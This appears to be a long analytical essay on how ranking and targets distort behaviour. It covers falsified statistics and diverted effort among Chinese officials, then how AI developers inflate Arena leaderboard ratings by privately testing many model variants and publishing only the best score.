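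These results do not rule out an effect. In seven of the eight budget comparisons, secretaries far from the cutoff spent a smaller share on infrastructure than those close to it, as the theory predicts. But the differences could have arisen by chance, and the comparisons overlap, so they are not seven separate pieces of evidence. Borrowing showed no consistent pattern. Secretaries could also have competed in ways that neither measure captures, such as courting investors.

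The result is also hard to reconcile with Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang's finding that cities grew faster when their secretaries had fewer rivals. Their design has an advantage because the number of rivals is fixed in advance, whereas a secretary's place in the growth ranking depends on the city's recent economy, which may itself affect spending and borrowing. But they measure growth, which can rise for reasons other than effort. It is therefore still unclear whether promotion motivated city leaders.

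Officials told Pang and colleagues during fieldwork that performance could help but was never the only route to promotion. They could also cultivate superiors, profess loyalty or pay bribes. More of them seemed concerned with completing assigned tasks and avoiding punishment than with winning promotion. Pang and colleagues suggest that fear of failure may be the stronger motive and that leaders with poor prospects may work hardest, but their comparison of secretaries near the bottom with those near the cutoff does not show this.

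### County leaders

The link between growth and promotion is clearest among county leaders. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) compared three tiers of government from 1999 to 2007. Economic performance improved the promotion chances of county leaders but not those of city or provincial leaders. The study applied the same approach to every tier, so differences in method are unlikely to explain this contrast.

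Pang and colleagues list ten earlier studies of performance and promotion, some of which cover several tiers. The table counts their results by tier, leaving out the study of the Central Committee.

| Tier | Tests | Tests that found a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Province | 6 | 2 |
| City | 5 | 1 |
| County | 2 | 2 |

This count is only a rough guide. One of the two positive provincial results concerns revenue paid to the central government rather than GDP growth. Pang and colleagues also count Jia and colleagues' study as negative, although it found a link for connected leaders. Both county tests, by Landry and colleagues and by Wiebe, cover the same years, so they are not independent. But Su and Tao, who criticize the tournament account, list two more studies with positive results for counties. One covers county party secretaries from 1999 to 2008, and the other, by Zeng and Wong,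 covers city and county leaders from 1997 to 2016.

Performance may count for more at this level because superiors know less about junior officials' competence. But Landry and colleagues found that county party secretaries also benefited from ties to the party secretary one level up.

The lower tiers also provide more direct evidence of ranking. In interviews in 2011, Yao and Zhang learned that city and county governments used scoreboards to rank the officials below them, in some cases every month. The main items included growth in tax revenue, road building and GDP. In one county, an official who came last twice in a row would lose the post, so ranking there was used to punish the worst performers instead of promoting the best.

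Su and Tao found that such numerical scoring was common for township officials, rarer for county and city officials, and undocumented for provincial leaders. Formal appraisals covered much more than economic results, relied heavily on the opinions of colleagues and superiors, and had no official link to promotion. The system spread only in the second half of the 1990s, so it cannot explain the rapid growth of the 1980s.

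The tournament account is therefore best supported for county leaders from the late 1990s onwards. There is evidence that growth helped them rise and that at least some superiors ranked them. The evidence does not yet show that the hope of promotion made them work harder. Kostka and Yu found that very few moved straight to a city's top post, which is a reason to doubt that it did. The post they could realistically compete for was usually a lesser one in the city government.

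## When do ranked officials falsify the measure?

Superiors often judge Chinese officials on figures that the officials' own subordinates compile. Local statistical bureaus formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide their staff's promotions, as Hsieh, Song and colleagues explain in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019). An official can therefore get a better record by having the figures falsified, without improving local conditions.

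Falsification is hard to study because a successful false report looks like a true one. Researchers either compare the reported figure with an independent measure of the same thing, or look for suspiciously many results that barely meet a superior's requirement.

### Mayors and the One Child Policy

The fullest evidence comes from birth control. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, the 2019 version of the study by Suárez Serrato and colleagues, covers 697 mayors in 211 cities from 1985 to 2000. The One Child Policy, which began in 1979, limited urban couples to one child and allowed more exceptions in the countryside. Officials enforced it with sterilizations, coerced abortions and fines that could take 10–25% of a family's yearly income for 7 to 14 years. Resistance was strong, and local officials considered enforcing the policy their hardest task.

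Every five years the central government set each province a target for natural increase, which is births minus deaths per 1,000 people. Local workers kept a card on every woman of childbearing age and recorded her births. The city government added up the figures and sent the total to the province. The workers' pay and careers did not formally depend on the total, but the mayor's career did, so the study treats the mayor as the most likely source of false figures.

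The central government knew about the problem. In 1992 a national survey found that official reports understated birth rates by 18%, and the leaders of the Guangxi region had to write a self-criticism.

Suárez Serrato and colleagues model the mayors' choice as a tournament with uncertain audits. Each mayor decides how hard to work, sees the true result and sends the governor a report. The governor audits everyone, fires any mayor proven to have lied, and promotes the remaining mayor with the best report. The audit always proves the lie if a report exceeds the truth by more than a certain factor, but only sometimes if the exaggeration is smaller.

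Suppose the factor is 1.2 and the chance of proof below it is 30%. A mayor with a true score of 10 who decides to lie will report 12, because reporting 11 carries the same risk and is less likely to win. The governor can guess that reports are 20% too high and mark them down, but must still punish liars. Without punishment, each mayor would gain by exaggerating a little more, and the reports would become meaningless.

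In this model, audit quality affects which mayors lie. When audits are likely to prove falsification, the ablest mayor is the first to become honest, because an honest report may still win. When they are unlikely to prove it, the least able mayor is the first, because even an inflated report would probably lose. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* makes a similar prediction about leaders and trailing contestants. In the Chinese data, mayors who missed their birth target falsified less than those who met it, which suggests weak audits. But part of this difference may arise because falsifying is one way to meet a target.

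### Reported births and actual births

Researchers can check the mayors' reports against the censuses of 1990 and 2000. A child aged four in the 1990 census was born in about 1986, so they can estimate how many births each city had in each year. Provincial leaders did not have these yearly figures when they decided on promotions.

| | Reported figures | Census figures |
|---|---|---|
| Average natural increase per 1,000 people | 7.7 | 8.3 |
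| Share of mayors below the target rate | 80% | 74% |
| Change in yearly chance of promotion when the rate is lower by 1 per 1,000 (mayors who met the target) | +1.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Change in the rate in audit years | +0.04 | −0.29 |

In a city of five million people, the gap between the two averages is about 3,000 unreported births a year.

The gain of 1.7 percentage points from a lower reported birth rate was about the same as the gain from a 10% increase in the city's GDP. The average chance of promotion was 13.2% a year. Only mayors who had met the target gained from a lower reported rate, and reported births made no detectable difference for the rest. Superiors seem to have used a fixed target to decide who qualified and then favoured the qualifiers with the best reports, much as in the contests that *Tournaments with a Standard* analyzes.

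The effect also varied between provinces as tournament theory predicts. It was 3.8 points where competition for promotion was fairly weak (a quarter of the way up the range) and only 0.3 points where it was fairly strong (three-quarters of the way up). It was also smaller where birth figures were noisier and so a poorer guide to a mayor's ability.

Well-connected mayors might have reported fewer births but been promoted for other reasons. To address this, Suárez Serrato and colleagues used changes in the targets. When a new five-year plan tightened a province's target, mayors already in office looked worse against it, regardless of their connections. By this method, a birth rate lower by 1 per 1,000 raised the chance of promotion by 2.8 percentage points. Both this estimate and the 1.7-point estimate are fairly imprecise and significant only at the 10% level.

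Actual births, measured by the census, had no detectable link to promotion. The estimate is −0.2 points, and even the top of its margin of error, about 0.8 points, is less than half the effect of reported births. Superiors apparently rewarded the reported number whether or not it was accurate.

### Did false reports defeat selection?

Suárez Serrato and colleagues go further and conclude that falsification made the contest useless for finding able mayors. According to their model, when everyone lies,

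winner's expected ability = q × (winner's expected ability with verifiable figures) + (1 − q) × (average ability)

The weight q falls as audits get weaker. If audits never produce proof of small exaggerations, q is zero and the governor does no better than by promoting a mayor at random.

This result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, in which every liar exaggerates by the same factor. Suppose three mayors have true scores of 10, 9 and 8, and each adds 20%. They report 12, 10.8 and 9.6, so the best mayor still comes first. An audit could catch the best mayor, but that is less likely when audits are weak. Selection fails more easily if some mayors can exaggerate more than others without being caught. If the mayor who scored 8 can safely add 60%, that mayor reports 12.8 and wins. Such differences are plausible, but the model leaves them out.

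The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the data, which have some weaknesses. The regressions in the table include both reported and actual births, so they measure what actual births add once the reported figure is known. Superiors had not seen the census figures and could not act on them. The census estimate could have been close to zero even if the reports had been accurate enough that promoted mayors were better than average.

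Most of the regressions also compare the same mayor in different years, which removes lasting differences in ability, as in Su and Tao's study of provincial leaders. Regressions without this restriction showed no effect of actual births either, though they also included the reported figures. Finally, the census figures vary more between mayors than the reported ones do. If some of that variation is error, for instance from families moving between cities, it would hide part of any real link.

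There is good evidence that reports mattered more than actual births. It is plausible but less certain that the winners were no more able than the losers. "Ability" here has the narrow and disturbing meaning of success in preventing births, partly by coercion.

### What audits changed

National surveys and censuses acted as audits because the authorities could compare a city's reports with an outside count. The study treats the year before each one as an audit year (1987, 1989, 1991, 1994 and 1996). In those years, the gap between census and reported rates narrowed by about 0.33 per 1,000 people.

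The audits seem to have made mayors' reports more accurate mainly by pushing mayors to bring actual birth rates closer to the reported ones, which in this case meant stricter enforcement. In the 2019 figures, reported rates hardly changed, while actual rates fell by 0.29, or about 1,400 fewer births in a city of five million. The 2016 version of the paper had given the more obvious explanation, that mayors reported more honestly when someone was about to check.

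Even this interpretation is uncertain. All cities had the same audit years, so anything else that happened across China in those years could have produced the change. The study also finds that city GDP was about 19% above its trend in audit years, and suggests that mayors made up for weaker reports on births by producing or reporting more growth. That effect seems far too large for a survey of births to have caused, which makes it more likely that audit years differed in some other way.

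The central government conducted audits in only five of the study's fifteen years, and superiors had no continuous independent measure of births like the one automated monitors later provided for air pollution.

### Results that only just meet a target

Where no second measure exists, researchers can look at how results are spread around a target. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) applied this method to accidental deaths in China. In 2004 the central government began setting yearly ceilings on each province's accidental deaths, both in total and for causes such as traffic, fire and coal mining. Exceeding a ceiling could hold back officials' careers. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012.

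Suppose a province's ceiling is 1,000 deaths. Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they can hardly control the last few deaths of the year, so a total of 1,005 should be almost as common as one of 995. Fisman and Wang fitted a separate curve to the frequency of results on each side of the ceiling and found that the two curves did not meet. Totals just above the ceiling were much rarer than totals just below it, for deaths overall and for each of the seven narrower categories. The drop was smallest for fires and for workplace accidents that killed at least three people, which are probably harder to hide or relabel.

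The timing is also suspicious. At the end of September, only coal mining had a similar break at three-quarters of the yearly ceiling. Otherwise, the break appeared only in the last quarter, when officials knew how close they were to the ceiling.

Officials had some discretion over which deaths counted. A traffic death counted only if the victim died within seven days, so officials had a reason to keep a dying person alive until the eighth. They could also dispute whether a death at an unlicensed firm was a workplace death. The totals may have been too low even before any adjustment at the ceiling. China reported 7.6 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2005, about half the American rate.

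Some provinces made the threat to careers explicit with a "no safety, no promotion" rule for local officials. In provinces that introduced it during the study, the chance of exceeding a ceiling on deaths fell by about 10 percentage points from an average of 19%, although the estimate is imprecise. Results well below the ceiling were about as common as before. The rule seems mostly to have moved totals from just above the ceiling to just below it, since a general improvement in safety should have lowered deaths across the whole range.

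Fisman and Wang do not rule out real improvements. For example, an official near the limit in November might shut a dangerous mine until January. They also consider why officials did not report much lower totals. Very low figures might attract an audit, and each year's ceiling closely followed the deaths reported the year before. A province that reported 10% fewer deaths could expect a ceiling more than 5% lower the next year.

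Growth figures show the same kind of break. Lyu and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, found that prefecture-level cities just met their growth targets about five times as often as they just missed them, and provinces about four times as often.

Death ceilings and growth targets are both fixed, so these studies show how officials behave when their careers depend on meeting a number, but not what ranking them against each other adds to that pressure.

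Looking for a break in the reported figures would probably miss falsification in a pure tournament. Under a fixed target, an official who has reached the required level gains nothing from further exaggeration, so false results cluster there. In a tournament, an official at any level may gain from exaggerating further, because a rival may report more. False figures would therefore be spread over the whole range, with no break to find. Researchers then need an independent measure, as the census was for births. The grain claims of the Great Leap Forward suggest how far exaggeration can go when there is no level at which it stops paying off.

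### Invented growth and real growth

One check on GDP figures is to add up the provinces' output, which should roughly equal China's. Hsieh and colleagues found that the provincial total was 4–6% below the national figure in the mid-1990s, but 6% above it in 2006 and about 5% above it afterwards. The provincial total therefore grew about one percentage point a year faster than the national figure for a decade.

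The pattern of the excess fits the officials' incentives, though some of the excess could be honest double counting, for instance of firms that operate in several provinces. Superiors rewarded growth and investment, and by 2016 the investment that provinces reported exceeded the national figure by about 13% of GDP. Local and national figures for consumption, which superiors rewarded little, were almost the same.

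China's National Bureau of Statistics knows that local figures are unreliable and corrects them before it publishes national GDP. Hsieh and colleagues tested whether it corrected them enough by comparing reported output with receipts from value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between their sales and their purchases from other firms. Officials can exaggerate output, but firms are unlikely to pay tax on output that doesn't exist. Reported output and tax receipts grew at similar rates until 2007 or 2008, after which reported output grew faster. On this evidence, national growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate. Over six years, this difference would make the economy about a tenth smaller than the official figures imply.

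A second estimate gave similar corrections. It used night-time light seen from satellites, electricity use, rail freight, trade and national tax revenue, none of which local governments can easily manipulate. Hsieh and colleagues measured how these indicators related to local GDP before 2008, then used that relationship to predict later GDP. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the relationship stayed the same. An economy that shifts towards services may need less freight and electricity for each yuan of output, and changes in tax collection would cause a similar problem for the tax estimate. The agreement between two different methods makes the overstatement more credible, but neither shows which officials were responsible or whether they were competing with anyone.

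*Growth at the Margin* (Chen, 2025) studied growth targets in 339 cities over about twenty years. City party secretaries who missed their target had on average less than a 5% chance of promotion in a given year, compared with more than 10% for those who met it. Growth figures at or very near the target were 1.5 to 2 times as common as expected from a smooth distribution. This clustering fits what Lyu and colleagues found, but officials may have produced it either by changing the figures or by pressing local firms to produce more.

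To tell these apart, Chen compared manufacturing firms in cities that had just met their target with firms in cities that had just missed it. Reported output, sales and stocks of goods jumped at the target. Energy use and pollution also jumped. Firms have little reason to exaggerate these, and neither would rise if managers had only inflated their output figures. Chen estimates that more than 80% of the jump in firms' output was real. The jump was larger in cities that had fallen behind earlier in the year.

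The break in growth figures is therefore poor evidence of falsification by itself, because real last-minute effort can produce the same pattern. Even when the output was real, it was not always useful. Firms' inventories rose, so some of the goods went unsold.

Chen's result is compatible with a large overstatement of GDP, because it concerns the extra output of state-owned and larger private manufacturers around the target, while Hsieh and colleagues estimate the error in the whole economy's growth. Chen also accepts that some of the data may be false, and describes several known cases. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, admitted that it had inflated its GDP and fiscal revenue by more than 20% between 2011 and 2014. In 2021 the authorities held 278 people accountable after inspections found that some local governments had forced firms to inflate their figures by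 20%. Of these, 162 worked at township level and 94 at county level. This is not evidence that lower officials cheat more, because townships and counties have far more officials than cities and provinces.

### The cases of June 2026

On 28 June 2026 the Party's anti-corruption authorities published three cases as part of a national campaign against false achievements. The text of the notice, carried by the state news agency Xinhua as *中央层面树立和践行正确政绩观学习教育工作专班、中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起政绩观偏差问题* (2026), describes the methods used in each case.

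The largest case was in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, which inflated its 2024 fiscal revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. In earlier years the city had given 15 plots of land to three companies it owned, and the companies had already used the land for public projects. In 2024 officials altered the original documents, changing the prices from zero to between 840,000 and 500 million yuan, and charged the companies for the land. The finance department recorded the payments as revenue, then returned the money as compensation for land acquisition.

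The city could then repeat the cycle with the same money. According to Xinhua, it put one of the plots through this cycle 18 times. If a company paid the city 100 million yuan and got it back 18 times, it would still have 100 million yuan, but the city would have recorded 1.8 billion yuan in revenue.

The other cases involved less money. A new district of Jiuquan, in the north-western province of Gansu, obtained 55.95 million yuan from special treasury bonds by presenting a decorative water park as flood and pollution control. Officials described a footpath as a maintenance road. The district spent 38.16 million yuan on features such as planted islands and viewing platforms, which obstructed floodwater. In Hangzhou, the district of Xiaoshan reported in December 2024 that two of its financing companies had cleared all their hidden government debt, which the government owes in practice but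 leaves out of its official accounts. The companies still had hidden debt, including 738 million yuan of new borrowing that the central government had forbidden.

Caixin's *China Auditor Exposes Local Governments Faking Debt Cleanups* (2026) reports that the national auditor found local governments other than Xiaoshan's concealing billions of yuan in hidden debt.

Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going*, calls the three cases the clearest examples yet of what the campaign is meant to stop. The Party had told local authorities more than a decade earlier to stop ranking places by GDP, but officials in these cases still falsified revenue, the purpose of a project and the repayment of debt. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) links the Nanning scheme to pressure to meet economic targets while a long property slump was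 reducing the city's income from land.

Here too, the pressure came from a fixed target. The notice blames officials' eagerness for quick success and does not mention rivals or promotions. The authorities chose these three cases as warnings, so they don't show how common such schemes are.

On 3 July Guangxi's leaders promised to investigate who had approved the scheme and to check the region's other cities for similar ones, according to the *Guangxi Daily*.

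## When does effort move to what is measured?

In effort diversion, unlike falsification, the measured result is real. An official who makes a factory treat its waste does make the river cleaner, but the loss falls on something that nobody measures. One test is whether a perfectly accurate audit would change the reported figure. An audit would have changed Nanning's fiscal revenue, so that was falsification. If a hospital kept a crash victim alive until the eighth day so that the death no longer counted as a traffic death, an audit would not change the count, so that would be effort diversion.

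Researchers need data on both the rewarded task and the neglected one to see the diversion of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. China's rivers provide unusually good data on both.

### Cleaning the river above the monitor

Rivers carry pollution downstream, so a monitoring station registers only what enters the water above it. Suppose one factory stands a kilometre upstream of a station and another a kilometre downstream. Each discharges 100 tonnes of waste a year and could halve that at the same cost. Cleaning up either factory would help the river about equally, but only cleaning up the upstream one would improve the reading. An official whose promotion depends on the reading therefore has a reason to spend everything on the upstream factory.

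*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) tested whether officials behaved this way. China's environment ministry had set up a national network of water-monitoring stations in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes, and chose the sites for features such as the river's depth and speed. Little depended on the readings until 2003, when Hu Jintao's government began to give pollution more weight. The ministry then set a water-quality target for each national station. Provinces passed the targets down to city and county leaders and made meeting them a criterion for promotion. In the eastern province of Jiangsu, the city of Huai'an had to raise water quality at four stations to the third-best of six grades by 2005.

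He and his co-authors compared firms just upstream of 161 stations with firms just downstream, using data from 2000 to 2007. The ministry had chosen the sites before the readings mattered to careers, so firms on the two sides should have been alike at first, and before 2003 they were similar in productivity, profit and size.

Afterwards, polluting firms just upstream produced much less from the same labour and capital than those just downstream. The gap was about 24% between firms in the same industry at the same station, and up to 32% in looser comparisons. When He and colleagues followed the same firms over time, upstream firms' productivity fell by 19% relative to that of downstream firms after 2003. Upstream firms also released 52–57% less organic pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in the water. They had invested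 in treatment equipment, which adds nothing to output, and ran their plants for roughly 200 fewer hours a year.

The timing and location of the gap between upstream and downstream firms both suggest that the monitors caused it. The gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002, appeared in 2003 and peaked in 2006. It extended less than five kilometres upstream of a station, because pollution from farther away mostly disperses before reaching it. Industries that pollute little had no gap. In 2004, officials also charged downstream firms less than half as much in discharge fees as upstream firms, although the downstream firms polluted more.

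Career prospects seem to have mattered too. The productivity gap was large under city party secretaries young enough to be promoted, but small and statistically insignificant under those close to or past the age limit of 57. These two estimates alone are too imprecise to show that the groups differed, but the pattern held when the researchers followed individual secretaries past the age limit.

Officials appear to have spared the downstream firms rather than moved dirty production to them. When He and colleagues replaced the downstream firms in their comparison with similar firms far from any monitoring station, they found no significant sign that production had shifted from one side of a station to the other. In later years, however, polluting firms increasingly avoided sites just upstream of a station.

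China's rivers did become cleaner. Industrial COD discharges fell by 27.6% between 2000 and 2007, and the average station reading improved by more than half a grade between 2002 and 2007. But the readings probably exaggerate the improvement. The ministry had placed the stations to represent the surrounding water, and officials then gave special treatment to the few kilometres of river that determined the readings.

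The river study also shows how diversion and falsification can substitute for each other. At most stations, technicians tested the water by hand, so local officials could interfere. Automatic stations sent their data straight to the central government. The productivity gap was about 26% at manual stations and 69% at automatic ones, although the second figure comes from only 932 firms and is very imprecise. Officials who could alter a reading had less need to pressure firms. Making readings harder to falsify therefore seems to have produced more real cleaning, but in the same favoured places.

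The targets for the stations were fixed. The prospect of promotion strengthened officials' response to these targets, but He and colleagues did not test whether superiors also ranked cities against one another on water quality.

### One pollutant among many

Officials could also choose which pollutants to reduce. The national plans for 2001–2005 and 2006–2010 each required a 10% cut in chemical oxygen demand (COD), another fixed target. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016) studied the Yangtze and argued that the focus on COD gave officials little reason to make costly efforts against other pollutants, including petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol, which do more harm.

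How much firms neglect other pollutants should depend on whether the equipment that removes the targeted one also removes them. He and colleagues also examined ammonia nitrogen, a toxic pollutant that received much less attention than COD in the national targets of the time. Firms just upstream of a monitor released less of it per unit of output, so treatment plants bought to reduce COD may have removed some ammonia as well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two tasks would then be complements. The evidence is limited because nearly half the firms reported no ammonia figures. Lead and mercury usually need different treatment, so there is less reason to expect the same benefit for them.

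Cities on the lower Yangtze also regulated industry more strictly than cities on the upper river, and polluting activity became concentrated upstream. Pollution released there passes through more of the river and reaches more poor residents. The 2018 version of the Yangtze study focuses on this movement of industry, and its abstract no longer mentions the untargeted pollutants. This omission is a reason to be more cautious about the claim that officials neglected them.

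Something similar happened with air pollution after 2006, when the central government began requiring cities to cut sulphur dioxide. Each target was fixed for the city as a whole, so its officials could decide who would benefit from the cleaner air. In *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) found that for every 1% cut required of a city, emissions fell by 0.71% less in its rural counties than in its urban ones. The incidence of illness was 0.35% higher in the rural counties, and they found no evidence that these counties gained output or jobs in return.

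### Growth paid for with debt

GDP is a much broader measure than a river reading, but officials can still raise it in ways that do little good. It includes the cost of building a road even if nobody needs the road. China's accounting rules also let local governments count part of a project's value while construction is under way. Many local governments keep a reserve of projects ready to start. If money is available, an official who is behind target in the summer can therefore raise growth by December by starting one of these projects, without falsifying anything.

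*Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports that growth targets rose at each step down the government hierarchy. Local governments also readily raised targets they had beaten but hesitated to lower those they had missed.

High city growth targets became a problem when China's economy slowed. The average city target exceeded actual national growth every year from 2011 to 2019. The gap was more than four percentage points at the start and about one point in the later years.

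Local governments responded to shortfalls with real spending. For each percentage point by which a province missed its target, its infrastructure investment rose by an amount equal to about 0.4% of provincial GDP. A city that fell one point short increased its land sales by about 0.07% of its GDP. Its debt, including that of the financing companies through which it borrowed, was also higher by about 0.76% of its GDP.

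These estimates compare places that grew equally fast but had different targets, which is meant to separate the pressure of the target from the effects of a slump. But an ambitious leader may both set a high target and borrow freely, so high targets and borrowing could be correlated even if the targets did not cause the borrowing.

To estimate the total debt that resulted, Chang and his co-authors added up the differences between city targets and national growth from 2011 to 2019, which came to 18.4 percentage points:

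18.4 × 0.76 = 14.0% of GDP

This figure is rough. The 0.76 comes from a regression on 2015–2022 data that estimates how much debt a city owed, but the calculation treats it as new debt added each year. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any extra borrowing by cities that met their targets, so the true figure could be higher.

The same data help explain why so many growth figures land on or just above the target, a pattern Lyu and colleagues had found. Provinces that hit their target exactly had increased infrastructure investment by about 1.25% of GDP more than otherwise similar provinces. Some of the clustering therefore reflects construction rather than invented output, which agrees with Chen's finding that manufacturers' extra output at the target was mostly real.

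GDP growth became a less and less reliable guide to the rest of the economy. Chang and colleagues measured how closely it tracked three other signs of economic health before and after the financial crisis.

| What went with faster local GDP growth | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth of listed firms, per extra point of provincial GDP growth | +1.77 points | −0.07 points |
| Growth in retail sales, per extra point of provincial GDP growth | +0.90 points | +0.06 points |
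| City productivity, per standard deviation of city GDP growth | +0.16 standard deviations | +0.04 standard deviations |

All three links were statistically significant in the first period, and none was in the second. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the drop for firms' revenue is clear, but the drops for retail sales and productivity could be due to chance.

A measure can lose its meaning even if every figure is accurate. Suppose that, without intervention, one province's GDP would grow by 9% and another's by 6%, and that firms' revenue would grow by 12% in the first and 6% in the second. GDP growth then correctly indicates which province has the healthier firms. Now suppose both provinces adopt a target of 9%, and the weaker one borrows to build roads that add three points of growth. If the roads do little for local firms, both provinces report 9%, but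 firms' revenue still grows twice as fast in the first. GDP growth no longer distinguishes the provinces because it now reflects how hard each government worked to reach the target.

This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. GDP growth had been a good sign of prosperity while it came mostly from firms and households. Officials under pressure to raise it used the means they controlled most directly, which were less closely tied to prosperity. Chang and colleagues suggest that new infrastructure brought diminishing returns after decades of building, and that local government borrowing left less credit for private firms.

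False GDP figures would have weakened the same links, so the table cannot distinguish diversion from falsification. Chang and colleagues doubt that false reporting alone could have kept growth so smooth for nine years, and the extra investment and debt show that at least part of the response was real. In a comment published with their paper, the economist Kenneth Rogoff is more suspicious of the official statistics and notes that China currently bans people from questioning them. Another commentator, David Yang, raises the still-open question of how much of the overreporting that earlier researchers detected was real growth of a less useful kind.

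Local governments were probably responding to both rank and a fixed target. They choose their own targets, and Chang and colleagues argue that they aim high partly to stand out from rival governments. Once they have announced a target, they have to meet it whatever their rivals do. The evidence on investment and debt concerns this effort to meet the target. The role of rivalry in setting the target is less certain because, as Yang points out, a government might also aim high to motivate its subordinates or to leave itself a safety margin.

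### Grain in the Great Leap famine

The most serious case that researchers have linked to career incentives is the famine of 1959–1961, which followed the Great Leap Forward and killed tens of millions of people. Provincial leaders collected grain from the countryside for the state. The central government could count this grain but could not easily see how much food the villages had left.

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, asked why some provinces took much more grain than others. They compared provincial leaders who were full members of the Party's Central Committee with those who were alternate members, one rank lower. According to a summary relayed by Farley (2011) in *Displays of Loyalty…*, alternate members had more to gain from impressing the centre because they could still hope to become full members. The next rank above full member was the Politburo, which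 had about 20 members, most of them founders of the Party or veterans of its early wars, so a full member without such a past had little chance of joining it.

Kung and Chen found that excess grain procurement was about 3% higher in provinces under alternate members. The excess death rate was also higher by about 1.11 per 1,000 people, or about 33,000 additional deaths a year in a province of 30 million. They estimate that leaders' political rank explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

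The state received real grain at the expense of the villages, so this was effort diversion. Falsification made the damage worse, because exaggerated harvest reports made it look as if the villages could spare the grain.

Alternate and full members may also have differed in experience, the kind of province they governed, or other ways. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, therefore compared leaders ranked close to the line between the two groups, who should have been more alike. Among these leaders, the difference in procurement was three times as large as between the two groups as a whole. This fits tournament theory's prediction that effort is greatest among contestants close to winning. But China had fewer than 30 provinces at the time, so only a few leaders can have been near the line.

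Seats on the Central Committee were scarce, and Zhou describes provinces trying to outdo one another in this period, which suggests a contest by rank. But provinces also had fixed procurement quotas. Comparing leaders who had more to gain with leaders who had less cannot show whether the contest or the quotas drove them, or whether the centre ranked provinces by the grain they delivered.

The finding is also disputed. *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?* (*Journal of Contemporary China*, 2014) considered political loyalty as well as career incentives. A leader who believed in the Great Leap might have taken too much grain even with no hope of promotion. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published Kung and Chen's study, warned that it may contain errors, including inaccurate descriptions of the statistical models behind some of its estimates. Kung and Chen's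 study is therefore much weaker evidence of effort diversion than the river study.

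## What has public ranking done to AI leaderboards?

Much of the evidence on Chinese officials concerns fixed targets, such as a growth rate or a ceiling on deaths. Public AI leaderboards are closer to a pure tournament, because models have no set score to reach and developers gain by outranking their rivals.

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in May 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), such rankings influence users' choice of models, funding decisions and developers' revenue. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

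### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It gives each contestant a rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

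chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A is rated 1300 and B is rated 1200, the exponent is −0.25, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of their contests. With a lead of only 10 points, A should win 51.4%.

A computer program finds the ratings that make the votes most probable. If A and B were the only models and A had won 640 of 1,000 votes, the program would rate A about 100 points higher than B. It can also compare two models that have never been matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Each rating therefore depends partly on votes between other models. If B starts losing to C more often, A's earlier wins over B raise A's rating less.

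### Publishing the best of several scores

A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so if a developer enters several copies of the same model, the highest rating will usually be too high, like the winner's score in the earlier example of ten candidates. The table shows how much too high it would be on Arena, assuming that each copy wins about half its votes. The standard error of a rating is then about 347/√votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. These rough figures ignore ties and errors in the opponents' ratings.

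| Identical copies tested | Average excess in the best rating, 1,000 votes each | Average excess in the best rating, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

If the developer publishes only the best rating, new votes will on average lower it, even though no model has improved and nobody has falsified a vote.

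Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large developers could do this. They examined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and published a score only if the developer released the model. They found that between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private variants and Meta tested 27, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Academic laboratories tested none. The variants' scores are not public, so these counts do not show how much any developer gained.

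The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They used some of these models for a live test. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena's operators replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. With margins of about 20 points either way, the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 points is ordinary luck. But a developer that publishes the better of two scores can gain several places from that luck.

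Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, which produced much larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the detailed account. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. Both are larger than the table's figures for luck alone, because the simulated variants differed in true skill.

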